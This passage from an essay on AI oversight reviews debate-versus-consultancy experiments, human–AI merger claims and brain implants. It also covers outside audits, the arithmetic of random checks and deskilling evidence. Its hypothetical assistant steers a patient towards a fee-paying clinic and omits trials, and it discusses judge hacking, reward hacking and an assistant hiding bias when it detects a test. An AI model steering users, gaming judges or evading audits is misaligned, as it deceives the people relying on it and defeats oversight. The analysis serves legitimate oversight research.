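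In 2025 the same researchers addressed obfuscated arguments with prover–estimator debate, a recursive design that applies the same procedure to smaller and smaller parts of the problem. They intend it to reduce the difficulty and do not claim that the design removes it for every argument. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) analyses how much oversight debate demands from the human judge.

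These results concern idealised judges. A real judge may make the same mistake repeatedly, and theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues (2026) shows that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting such mistakes. We therefore need experiments to determine whether debate helps actual people.

### Debate against a single adviser

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge may question it. They assign the answer at random, so the system argues for the correct one about half the time.

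In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. They chose 68 people as judges, half who accepted mainstream views about the disease and half who were sceptical. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with reference sources to cite. Judges recorded an answer, questioned the AI over three rounds, and then answered again. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions.

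Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. Judges with mainstream views benefited most from debate, with 71.1% accuracy afterwards compared with 55.9% after a consultancy. Sceptical judges scored 69.0% after a debate and 64.3% after a consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

The consultancy sessions also show that a single argument can often change a judge's mind. Judges who began with the wrong answer changed to the right one 75% of the time when the consultant was right, while those who began with the right answer gave it up 51% of the time when the consultant was wrong. Judges could therefore distinguish good arguments from bad ones, but only to some extent.

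Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the subject, for example that such aircraft had never existed. Before and after the procedure, the judges chose between two specific statements, one true and one false. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the debates, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers divided the 507 human judges among five conditions, including debate, consultancy and group discussion.

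Among people who read a debate and then judged the same question alone, the share choosing the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who questioned a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. Guessing would have given 50%. The debate group started ten points lower than the consultant group and finished nine points higher, so much of its gain may reflect its poor start.

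After judges read a debate, their confidence was a fairly good guide to whether they were right. Across the debate and group discussion conditions, 61.3% of the answers judges gave after reading a debate were right, compared with 74% of those they gave with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A patient who is still unsure after reading a debate therefore has reason to take that doubt seriously.

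Carro and colleagues found that weaker AI judges gained little from debate. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When Sonnet 4 was instructed to hold a false belief about the subject, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after a debate. The instructions also told it to change its mind if it heard good enough reasons, so the result may partly reflect how it handled conflicting instructions.

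Rahman and colleagues got a better result from AI judges given human-like backgrounds and beliefs. After debate, these judges were 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for people. Both studies found that debate can help human judges, but they give little reason to use a third AI system as the judge without first testing that system's judgment.

### When people know the AI is usually right

A real user rarely faces an adviser that is right only half the time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, truthfully told people that the AI was right most of the time but not always. In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, once alone and again after talking to GPT-3.5. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly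 beforehand. Half the participants first read arguments by the model for both possible answers.

People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after the conversation, significantly worse than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's original answer. Those who read both arguments scored 73% and the rest 69%, a difference too small to establish a benefit. Reading both arguments made people more cautious. On average, the odds they gave to the model's answer roughly tripled, while the others' odds rose fivefold. Those who read both arguments were also more accurate when the model was wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that analysis.

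In 72 cases, a person reached the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the person caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer by asking in different ways, or both. These methods would work less well against a system that stuck to a consistent false story. In another 20, the model changed its answer and argued for the right one.

The second study gave people more time and access to the internet. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read an answer by GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

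The list of suggested questions did not help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people who didn't. Experts thought that only about 40% of the questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Even an adviser that doesn't intend to mislead may be poor at telling people how to catch its mistakes.

After their research, people in both groups became more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Offering some of them $15 for each correct answer didn't prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute the effect to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. A patient who searches online for the claims in her assistant's recommendation may find that several are true and conclude that the recommendation is sound. But searching for those claims won't turn up the physiotherapy trials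 that the assistant left out.

Ten more people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 87.5% and 89.6%, better than any of the 106 who had seen the AI's answers, and two scored below 60%. This group was too small to show that good researchers do better without AI, but its results are a reason to test the idea.

### Why the results differ

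The experiments' results differ partly because they were measured against different baselines. A judge who always followed the AI would score very differently in each experiment.

| Study and procedure | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy if the judge always followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | Impossible, since the debaters disagree |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | About 50% |
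| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Impossible, since the debaters disagree |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | About 50% |
| Recchia and colleagues, conversation with the AI | 55% | 71% | 75% |

Debate easily outperforms consultancy, in which a judge hears from only one adviser, when that adviser is wrong half the time. Suppose a judge who hears both sides is right 70% of the time, whatever the question. Debate then makes her more accurate if the adviser she usually follows is right less than 70% of the time, and less accurate if that adviser is right more often.

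The patient doesn't know which side of that line she is on, and she can't tell from her assistant's general reputation. Suppose the assistant is right on 95% of ordinary questions, but only half the time when a paying clinic is involved. If one question in ten involves such a clinic, the assistant is right about 90% of the time overall. She should usually follow its advice without a debate, but she would do better to hear both sides on where to have her operation.

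The judge's prior beliefs also matter. Many of Carro and colleagues' judges started with false beliefs about the subject, which a debate could correct. Recchia and colleagues' participants mostly knew nothing about Lojban or the law of evidence. They mainly believed that the adviser was usually right, and reading an argument for the other answer weakened the adviser's influence only a little. Recchia and colleagues warn that the same thing can happen in a debate if the judge knows, or can guess, which side the AI really favours. The patient would therefore do better to read the two cases before she learns what her assistant recommends.

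Debate also seems to work best when the debaters have evidence that the judge lacks. In experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024), the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, and debate beat consultancy. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when the debaters had no such advantage, judges did no better overall after a debate than when they answered the question without one. Carro and colleagues suggest that this explains their results with AI judges, which, unlike most people, probably knew many of the facts already and had little left to learn.

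A similar cause may explain an earlier success, a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues in which people who used an AI did better than people or the AI alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who had longer conversations with the AI were less often right. They suspect that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the AI's. This strategy doesn't require people to judge arguments. It works when the person and the AI each know things the other doesn't, so it becomes less useful as AI systems learn more.

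A debate helps the patient most if one side has found the physiotherapy trials and can show them to her. Two systems working only from her assistant's summary could not do this. Two copies of the same model may also overlook the same trial.

### When the advisers are very persuasive

Persuasive skill has opposite effects in the two procedures. Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with a stronger consultant and became less accurate, since the consultant was still wrong half the time. In a debate, making both systems more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. That fits Irving and colleagues' claim that lies are easier to refute than to tell, in which case extra skill should help the honest side more.

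The benefit of debate depends on the judge's weaknesses not favouring the false side. Researchers call it *judge hacking* when a debater wins by exploiting the judge's biases instead of by being right. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained AI debaters on mathematical problems with a weaker AI as the judge. Accuracy rose, but the debaters also learned to hack the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2026) compared debate training with a standard method of training with AI feedback. Debate training led to less of a related problem, in which a system earns its reward without doing what its trainers wanted. Debate may therefore make such exploitation less common, but it doesn't prevent it.

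A system can also be more persuasive because it has information about the listener. Rahman and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems persuade people especially well in private conversation when they tailor their arguments to the person's background. The patient's assistant has read her medical records and a year of her messages, and the rival system has read neither. The rival may therefore argue less persuasively for physiotherapy only because it lacks this information. She could make the contest fairer by giving both systems the same medical records and keeping her messages from both, but only if she can get the records without going through her assistant.

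## What tight coupling to one AI does to a person's other sources

The patient with the damaged disc can use a second surgeon or a debate only if the second surgeon's letter reaches her and she can get her records without going through her assistant. Both become harder as one AI supplies more of what she sees and remembers. Some people still want to bring humans and AI as close together as possible because they see it as a way for humans to keep up.

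The best-known advocate of merging humans with AI is Elon Musk, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink. In an interview reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that humans must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI. He also hoped that symbiosis with AI would stop governments and large corporations from monopolising intelligence.

In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk* (2024), Musk says that Neuralink's long-term aim is to improve the symbiosis between humans and AI by "increasing the bandwidth of the communication". He estimates that a person communicates less than one bit per second, averaged over a day, while an AI might manage terabits. He says that even a benign AI would get bored waiting, and that a conversation with a human would be "like talking to a tree" for it. He still held this view in September 2026. 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强*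 (2026), a Chinese news summary of an interview, reports him saying that any technology that speeds up human communication will improve the alignment between people and machines.

More bandwidth would reduce misunderstandings. If the patient could convey everything she fears about an operation, her assistant would be less likely to misjudge what she wants. But more bandwidth wouldn't remove the bias created by a referral fee. In Crawford and Sobel's example, an adviser with a bias of 1/20 can credibly tell her only which of three intervals contains the right treatment. That takes fewer than two bits, so a faster connection wouldn't let him credibly tell her more. Musk expects communication to become "far more verbose" as data rates rise, but that may not help her, since Wagner describes regulators overwhelmed by true but trivial detail.

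Musk also suggests that humans would be the merger's "source of will". In his account, the brain's limbic system, which he associates with basic drives, supplies the wants, the cortex does the thinking, and phones and computers already form a third layer. In a benign future, he says, AI may simply be trying to make the limbic system happy. But a person can supply all the will and still have no control over the decision, like the patient who wants to get better as much as ever while her assistant steers her to the paying clinic.

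The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted the value of brain implants in *Superintelligence* (2014). Surgery carries risks such as infection and bleeding, and healthy people can get most of the same benefits from devices outside the body. The eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, so the limit is how fast the brain can make sense of them. Bostrom doesn't fully answer Musk, who complains mostly about how slowly information leaves the brain, not how slowly it enters. Still, his points suggest that a person can become tightly coupled to an AI without surgery, through a phone and earphones.

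### What brain implants can do in late 2026

Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received the first Neuralink implant in January 2024. Its electrodes record activity in the motor cortex, which controls movement, and software turns that activity into commands for a computer. Arbaugh moves the cursor by thinking about where it should go, and he sees the result on a screen, as any other user would. *The Merge*, Vance's magazine profile of Arbaugh, describes the prospect of having AI "fused right into his brain", which goes further than what the device does.

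Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which summarises the company's own publications, reports 21 participants at the end of January 2026. Several reached 8 to 10 bits per second, about as fast as an able-bodied person using a mouse, and some typed up to 40 words a minute. In 2024 Musk thought a megabit per second, roughly 100,000 times faster, might be possible within five years. No health authority has approved the implant for general use. Synchron makes a competing device that surgeons thread through the blood vessels and that also reads signals from the motor cortex. Fierce Biotech's *Synchron’s brain-computer interface clears year-long safety study* describes six paralysed people who used it for tasks such as pointing and clicking.

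Neuralink is also running a trial called VOICE for people who have lost their speech. NDTV's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Brain Implant Helps Speech-Impaired Man Speak First Words* (2026) explains that software learns which patterns of brain activity go with which intended sounds, then produces text or a synthetic voice. The user has to make a deliberate, trained mental effort. Present systems can't browse memories or pick up stray thoughts, according to the Romanian news report *Cipul cerebral Neuralink transformă vorbirea mentală în cuvinte reale audibile de interlocutori* (Ziua News, 2026).

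The nearest thing to a merger so far is a prototype that Neuralink has tried with one person. The Polish report *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (Chip.pl, 2026) describes a VOICE participant who used his implant to give orders to an agent, based on the AI model Grok, that can carry out tasks on a computer. He also phoned his wife. Neuralink has not published detailed figures on speed, accuracy or reliability.

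All these devices read signals from the brain. Neuralink's planned implant for blind people, Blindsight, would send signals into it, turning camera images into electrical pulses in the visual cortex. Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles* reports that the company has never placed one in a person and has published results only from monkeys. Older medical devices, such as cochlear implants for deaf people and stimulators for Parkinson's disease, also send signals inward, but they deliver sound or pulses rather than an AI's advice.

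The people who have these implants are much less tightly coupled to an AI than the word "merge" suggests. A phone call to his wife gives a man who couldn't speak a new channel to somebody outside the system. An ordinary office worker whose AI assistant reads all her mail may depend on AI more than he does.

### Four degrees of coupling

Coupling can tighten gradually, and each step removes different channels.

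| Degree of coupling | What the AI now supplies | What remains outside it |
|---|---|---|
| She consults it on request | Answers to the questions she asks | Her mail, the news, other people, her own records and memory |
| It filters her mail and news | Also, which messages and articles she sees, and in what form | Talk in person, paper, her own records and memory, anything she looks up elsewhere |
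| It holds her records and drafts her choices | Also, what she can look back on and which options she considers | Talk in person, papers that others keep, what she remembers unaided, her own senses |
| An implant acts before she deliberates (imagined) | Also, actions she hasn't yet thought about, and perhaps perceptions | Other people and their records, and her own senses if the implant can't write to the brain |

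If the patient only consults the assistant when she has a question, it can mislead her about what she asks, but she can still learn something unexpected from a letter from the public hospital. Once the assistant filters her mail, she might miss that letter without knowing it existed. She could look for it only if something made her think of it.

When the assistant also keeps her records, she can no longer compare this month's advice with last month's for herself. If it draws up her options too, it may offer her three dates for the operation and leave out waiting. Commercial products have already taken a step in this direction. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) describes a ChatGPT feature, introduced in June 2026, that lets people connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories", which ChatGPT uses to personalise its answers.

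Nobody has an implant that acts on advice before its user has thought about it, but one of Neuralink's new functions shows how a point of deliberation can disappear for good reasons. Until recently, a VOICE participant had to press a physical button to start and stop the decoding of speech, so he deliberately chose when to be heard. The new software removes that step by detecting from brain activity that he intends to speak. People who are losing the use of their muscles need this because they will eventually be unable to press a button.

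### The argument that no check remains

If coupling becomes tight enough, a person may seem to have no way left of checking the AI. The argument has four steps:

1. To check an AI, a person needs a source that the AI neither selects nor rewrites.
2. Tight coupling routes most of her sources through the AI.
3. The AI also shapes the judgement with which she compares the sources that remain.
4. So no effective check remains inside the person.

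A source is independent if it has its own evidence, interests and route to the person, so a person needs a source that the assistant hasn't touched. Suppose the patient dictates a diary and her assistant tidies it up. In March she says that the surgeon expects the pain to settle by summer, and the assistant shortens this to "discussed outlook with surgeon". When the assistant recommends the operation in May, she looks at her diary and finds nothing against it, but she is only checking the assistant's advice against its own summary.

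However, a source can still serve as a check when the assistant only selects what she sees of it. If the assistant could choose which diary pages to show her but couldn't alter them, she could tell from the page numbers that page 41 was missing. A clinic's silence about its audited safety score is informative for the same reason. She could also detect rewriting if a friend kept a copy. The argument's first step can therefore be weakened to require only that the AI be unable to change or drop the source without her noticing. Few of the things a filtering assistant handles would meet even this requirement, since news articles and incoming letters aren't numbered in a way that would show her what was missing.

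### The channels that are left

Tight coupling means that most of a person's sources pass through the AI. A few others may not, and sometimes one is enough to check the AI's advice. Suppose the patient meets a friend once a month, without any devices. The friend has never seen the scan, but if she sees the patient walk across the park in April and twice around it in May, she has her own evidence that the back is healing without surgery.

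This gives less protection when the decision comes sooner. Suppose the friend has an independent 20% chance of noticing something wrong at each meeting. Over a year of monthly meetings, the chance that she notices at least once is about 93%. If the operation is three weeks away, they will meet at most once before it, so the chance is at most 20%. If the friend lacks the knowledge to spot the problem, the meetings aren't independent chances, and having more of them won't help.

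In the month between meetings, the assistant can also change how the person interprets the friend's remark. It can explain that back pain comes and goes and that a good spell means little, and it may be right. If the friend relies on the same assistant for her medical knowledge, her opinions about treatment may come from it too, though what she saw in the park does not.

A source that is still available is also useless if the patient stops using it. The best figures on this come from internet searches, where AI summaries now often appear above the usual links. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tracked the browsing of 900 adults in March 2025 and reported the results in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025). People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with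 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They were also more likely to end their browsing session after a page with a summary (26% compared with 16%).

These people mostly didn't open the sources, even though the links were on the same page. But the study was not an experiment. Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of question than others, and people may click less on those questions anyway. Someone who wants to know the boiling point of ethanol, for example, loses little by reading only one line. The figures also don't show how often the summaries were wrong, and even without a summary, people clicked on nothing in most visits. The figures are evidence that an AI's answer reduces people's use of other sources at the loosest degree of coupling, perhaps by about half, but they don't cover tighter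 coupling.

### A judgement that the AI has shaped

Getting an independent source and judging it are separate problems, as a sealed note shows. Suppose that before the patient starts using the assistant, she writes, "I don't want an operation unless my leg gets weaker," and leaves the note with her solicitor. A year later her leg is no weaker, but she is about to sign the consent form, and the solicitor gives her the note. No AI helped to write or deliver it. She reads it and thinks she was badly informed when she wrote it.

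That may be true. A year of reading ought to change a person's mind sometimes, and she can't tell from the note whether she has learned or been captured. It shows that she has changed, but she has to use her present judgement to decide whether the change was an improvement. The note would work better as an instruction she can follow without making a judgement, such as "have a surgeon who has never seen the assistant's summary examine you before you sign". She could still ignore it, but she would have to notice that she was doing so.

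Her judgement can still be useful after the AI has shaped it, just as students still catch the mistakes of teachers who shaped theirs. The argument depends on a stronger claim, that the shaping makes her approve the AI's errors in particular. Suppose she at first approves 90% of the assistant's right recommendations and 60% of its wrong ones, the same shares as the partly independent second adviser, whose agreement raised the odds that a recommendation was right from 4 to 1 to 6 to 1. If a year of coupling changes those shares to 98% and 95%, she rejects one wrong recommendation in twenty instead of two in five, and her approval raises the odds only to about 4.1 to 1.

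Nobody has measured such a change over a year. But the experiment by Rahman, Cowan and Desai shows that an AI can change a person's decision without changing what she thinks of the AI. They asked 240 people to rank three drug-company stocks that were about equally good investments. Each person then discussed the stocks with an AI that argued for a ranking assigned in advance, and ranked them again. For half the participants, the AI framed its arguments around their circumstances and values, without changing the recommendation or the evidence.

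With this tailoring, 59.2% of people reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% without it. The odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking roughly doubled (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38). Yet people's ratings of the AI did not detectably change on any of seven measures, including how correct, intelligent and trustworthy they thought it was. Adapting the AI's manner of speaking to people's personalities had no reliable effect on their rankings.

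A patient who uses her trust in the assistant to decide when to check it would therefore get no warning. Participants noticed the tailoring and reported feeling more influenced, but they were still swayed. The experiment covered one conversation about a choice with no right answer, so it can't show that anyone decided worse. A sample of this size could also have missed a modest change in the ratings.

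Evidence from ordinary use points the same way, though less precisely. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. It looked for exchanges that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. Of the severe problems, potential distortion of beliefs was the most common, appearing in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

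In some of the worrying conversations, people repeatedly asked the assistant what to say to a romantic partner, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. It supplied the exact words, the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending them, and people seem to have sent the messages with little or no change. The assistant was drafting their choices, even though it advised them only when asked. A few people later regretted what they had sent, and one wrote "it wasn't me".

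Conversations with moderate or severe potential for these harms received a higher share of positive ratings than usual. Among rated conversations, such potential also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the mix of people who give ratings may have changed.

The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the person did next. A transcript also rarely shows whether the person consulted anyone else, so the study can't measure how often AI use displaces other advisers. Even someone who asks an assistant for every word of a message may have plenty of them. The study covers one company's product. Its low rate of severe cases counts against the idea that typical users have already lost their judgement.

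### From weak checks to none

The argument's conclusion is stronger than its steps support. If most channels pass through the AI and the AI has partly shaped the patient's judgement, she still has a weak check on it, and how weak depends on the question. She can tell whether her leg hurts, but not that the AI has left out a trial she never heard of, and she can hardly tell that its arguments have changed what she wants.

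An implant that can read from the brain but not write to it shows which features of a merger would remove a person's remaining independent sources. Suppose the patient uses such an implant to run her assistant. Her eyes and ears still work as before, so the friend in the park and the pain in her leg remain outside the system.

An implant that only reads a person's brain activity still changes two things. First, the assistant might learn how she reacts to each argument before she says a word. Present implants read only trained, deliberate acts, but a device that could do this would help the assistant tailor its arguments to her much better than a questionnaire about her values would. Second, if she has lost her voice, the implant may become her only way to ask a friend for help. If the AI that advises her also completes her sentences, then any question she asks the friend about the AI passes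 through the AI first. An implant that only reads can then threaten an independent channel, because the channel has to carry her questions as well as the friend's answers.

An implant that also wrote to perception and memory could leave the patient with almost no independent sources of information. She might misremember how far she walked or what her friend said. No such device exists, and Blindsight, the closest one Neuralink has planned, is meant to produce simple vision.

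### Putting the check outside the person

The best reply is that the coupled person can't check her AI, so somebody else should. An outside checker can limit itself to what it can verify, such as whether a trial exists, whether the summary mentioned it, and whether the hospital's letter said "wait".

The patient cannot test her assistant for capture, because she has only her own case and one assistant, but an outside auditor can. The auditor could give the assistant 200 invented medical files twice, changing only which clinic pays the fee. Suppose the recommended clinic changes with the fee in 40 files, but in only 5 when the auditor repeats the files unchanged. The auditor can then conclude that the fee explains most of the 40 changes, without knowing the right treatment for anyone. The test would miss a bias that appears only in the version personalised for this patient, or one that the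 assistant does not show when it detects an invented file.

The auditor's warning must then reach the patient, but her assistant reads her mail. One solution is to let a trustee act on the warning directly. Suppose that before the patient becomes dependent on the assistant, she gives her sister the power to suspend it for two weeks. The sister hears from the auditor through a separate channel. She can suspend the assistant but can't choose a treatment, so that decision stays with the patient, who spends the two weeks talking to surgeons in person.

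If the sister needs the patient's consent at the time she suspends the assistant, the assistant can try to talk the patient out of it, and the check depends on the patient's own judgment again. If she doesn't need consent, she can cut the patient off from something the patient relies on and sincerely wants. Suspension must also leave basic functions running. A trustee who switched off an implant that speaks for its user would silence the person she was trying to protect, which is a reason to keep the software that decodes speech separate from the AI that gives advice.

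The reply works reasonably well for facts, and the pollution audits in Gujarat suggest that outside checks can change behaviour when the party under inspection doesn't choose or pay the inspector. But accepting the reply means accepting that the patient no longer controls the decision alone. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she keeps formal authority, while real authority depends on the assistant, the auditor and her sister. The auditor decides which matters count as verifiable, so whoever appoints the auditor has some influence over what the patient hears about her own case.

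Defenders of coupling can fairly answer that people already rely on others to check things for them. Few patients can check an anaesthetic, so they rely on regulators, hospitals and the training of doctors. But a patient today can learn from a newspaper or a neighbour that a regulator has failed her, whereas a tightly coupled patient would have to learn it from her assistant or from whichever outsiders could still reach her.

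If the auditor, the sister and the surgeons all merge with the same AI, the argument about the patient applies to each of them too. If they merge with different AIs, those systems may still share many errors. For an outside check to work, some people have to decline the merger, at least for the work of checking, and accept the slower communication that Musk wants to overcome.

Outside checks are weakest on matters that nobody can verify. An auditor can establish that the assistant left out half the trials, but not whether the patient should prefer another year of moderate pain to a small risk of serious harm, or whether she would hold her present view without a year of tailored arguments. On Musk's account, the role left for humans is to supply the will, but outside checkers have no good way to tell whether the patient's will is still her own.

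## What it costs to keep an independent check

A patient who keeps a surgeon, an auditor and her sister outside her assistant's influence has to spend money and time to do so. She also waits longer for a decision, sometimes rejects good advice, and shows her private records to more people. And she has to keep enough skill to understand what the three of them tell her.

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every breast screening scan. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial with about 106,000 women in which AI-supported reading cut the radiologists' workload by 44% compared with double reading and found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. A second human reading of every scan therefore takes a lot of radiologists' time, and a programme with a good AI system may not need it. But with fewer human readings, people have fewer chances to notice the AI's mistakes.

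Waiting for a second opinion can be worse for a patient than paying for it. If each extra week of back pain is as bad for the patient as losing £100, a three-week wait is equivalent to losing £300, which is more than the surgeon's £250 fee and brings the total cost of the opinion to £550.

Second opinions can lead people to reject good advice, a loss that is easy to overlook and grows with the AI's accuracy. In Lu and colleagues' study, second opinions made people less willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. If the shifts in their first experiment also occurred with an AI that is right 95% of the time, people would reject another 0.6 bad recommendations and 5.7 good ones out of every 100 they received.

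Sharing the patient's records with more checkers makes a leak more likely. If each organisation that holds them has a 2% chance of leaking them in a given year, her yearly risk is 2% with one holder and almost 8% with four. She can give a checker only her scan and her question, but then he can't tell whether the assistant used her private messages to tailor its arguments.

### How many random checks it takes to catch steering

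Suppose the assistant *steers* 2% of the patient's decisions, meaning that it recommends what serves its maker instead of what serves her. She checks some of its recommendations at random, and when one is steered, she has a 50% chance of recognising it. Each check then has a 1% chance of catching the assistant. The chance that *n* checks all fail to catch it is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at *n* = 299. If each check takes 20 minutes, she needs about 100 hours for a 95% chance of catching the assistant at least once.

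In general, if the assistant steers a share *s* of decisions and a check recognises steering with probability *r*, she needs about 3/(*sr*) checks.

| Chance that a check recognises steering | Checks needed | Hours at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 165 | 55 |
| 50% | 299 | 100 |
| 10% | about 1,500 | about 500 |
| 1% | about 15,000 | about 5,000 |

The assistant steers equally often in every row, so the difference comes entirely from how much the checker knows. A patient who recognises steering 10% of the time would do better to hire someone who recognises it 50% of the time, as long as an hour of his time costs less than five times as much as an hour of hers.

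More checks may not make up for ignorance at all. If the assistant influences the patient's choice only by leaving out trials, and she has no way to find out which trials exist, she will miss the omissions no matter how many checks she makes.

False alarms also become a bigger problem. Suppose a check wrongly flags 1% of honest recommendations. A patient who recognises steering half the time can expect about three real catches and three false alarms in 299 checks. If she recognises it only 10% of the time, she can expect about three real catches and 15 false alarms in 1,500 checks. She would then have to do more work to tell them apart.

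The assistant keeps advising her while she checks it. If she asks it ten questions a day and checks one of the answers, 299 checks take about ten months, and during that time it steers about 60 of her decisions.

### When the risk of being caught deters an adviser

A check can also work by making steering a bad bet. Let *c* be the chance that the patient checks a recommendation, *d* the chance that the check detects steering, *L* what the adviser loses if she catches it, and *G* what it gains by steering. The expected loss from steering is *c* × *d* × *L*, so steering doesn't pay if

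*c* × *d* × *L* > *G*.

Suppose the assistant's maker earns £500 from a steered referral and would lose £10,000 in cancelled subscriptions if caught. If a check detects steering half the time, the patient has to check more than 10% of these referrals to make steering unprofitable. If it detects steering only 10% of the time, she has to check more than half of them. She can check fewer when the maker has less to gain. If the fee is £50 and the check detects steering half the time, checking just over 1% is enough. The maker must not be able to predict which recommendations she will check, or it will steer the others.

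Dependence weakens the deterrent because it reduces *L*, the maker's expected loss from being caught. A patient who can't do without her assistant can't credibly threaten to replace it. If she and other customers would leave only one time in ten, *L* falls from £10,000 to £1,000. Even if she checked every referral and detected steering half the time, the maker would expect to lose only £500, which is no more than it gains.

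Staying may be the sensible choice for her, too. Suppose the assistant keeps her records and drafts her choices, and switching to another would cost her the equivalent of £2,000 in lost history and relearning. If steering costs her £300 a year and she expects to use the assistant for five more years, she loses £1,500 by staying and £2,000 by leaving. She could therefore catch the assistant steering her and still renew her subscription, and its maker can work this out too.

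She can restore some of the threat of leaving by keeping copies of her records in a form that another system can read, and by using a second assistant now and then. If that cuts the cost of moving to £500, it makes sense for her to leave. But the second assistant then holds her records too. A fine from a regulator doesn't depend on whether she leaves, and a regulator can also check the work of those doing the checking, as in the Gujarat pollution audits.

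### What happens to the person's own skill

If the patient loses skill by relying on the assistant, she will recognise its steering less often and find it harder to leave, which lowers both *d* and *L*. The evidence that such reliance reduces skill is mixed.

The best-known field study, published by Budzyń and colleagues in 2025, followed 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies, camera examinations of the bowel. Before their clinics began to use AI routinely, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news publisher, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop.

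This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) lists the published objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas, and nobody reported how long the doctors spent looking. Neither the number of adenomas per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, though one would expect both to fall if the doctors had become less skilled.

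A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI in colonoscopies and then had it taken away by the researchers. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after their use of AI. They measured the share of procedures in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

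| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from its results before. The trial could have missed a modest change, because a few of the less experienced doctors did very few procedures in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI in their other procedures, and that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using it. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to a person who never stops using her assistant. But a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues counts against this explanation. Their 53 doctors also used AI in some procedures but not others. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the doctors who already found the most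 adenomas kept improving in procedures without AI, and the others showed no significant change. Experience gained over the three years may have hidden some loss of skill.

Experiments outside medicine find a cost more consistently, though mostly over short periods and in people who are still learning. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), high-school students practised mathematics with GPT-4. Those with unrestricted access got 48% better grades in practice, but in an exam without it they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A version with safeguards to protect learning largely avoided the harm. This experiment is about failing to acquire a skill, which *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) distinguishes from losing one already acquired. The same review describes a randomised study of 52 software developers who were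 learning a new programming library. Those with AI help scored about 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those without.

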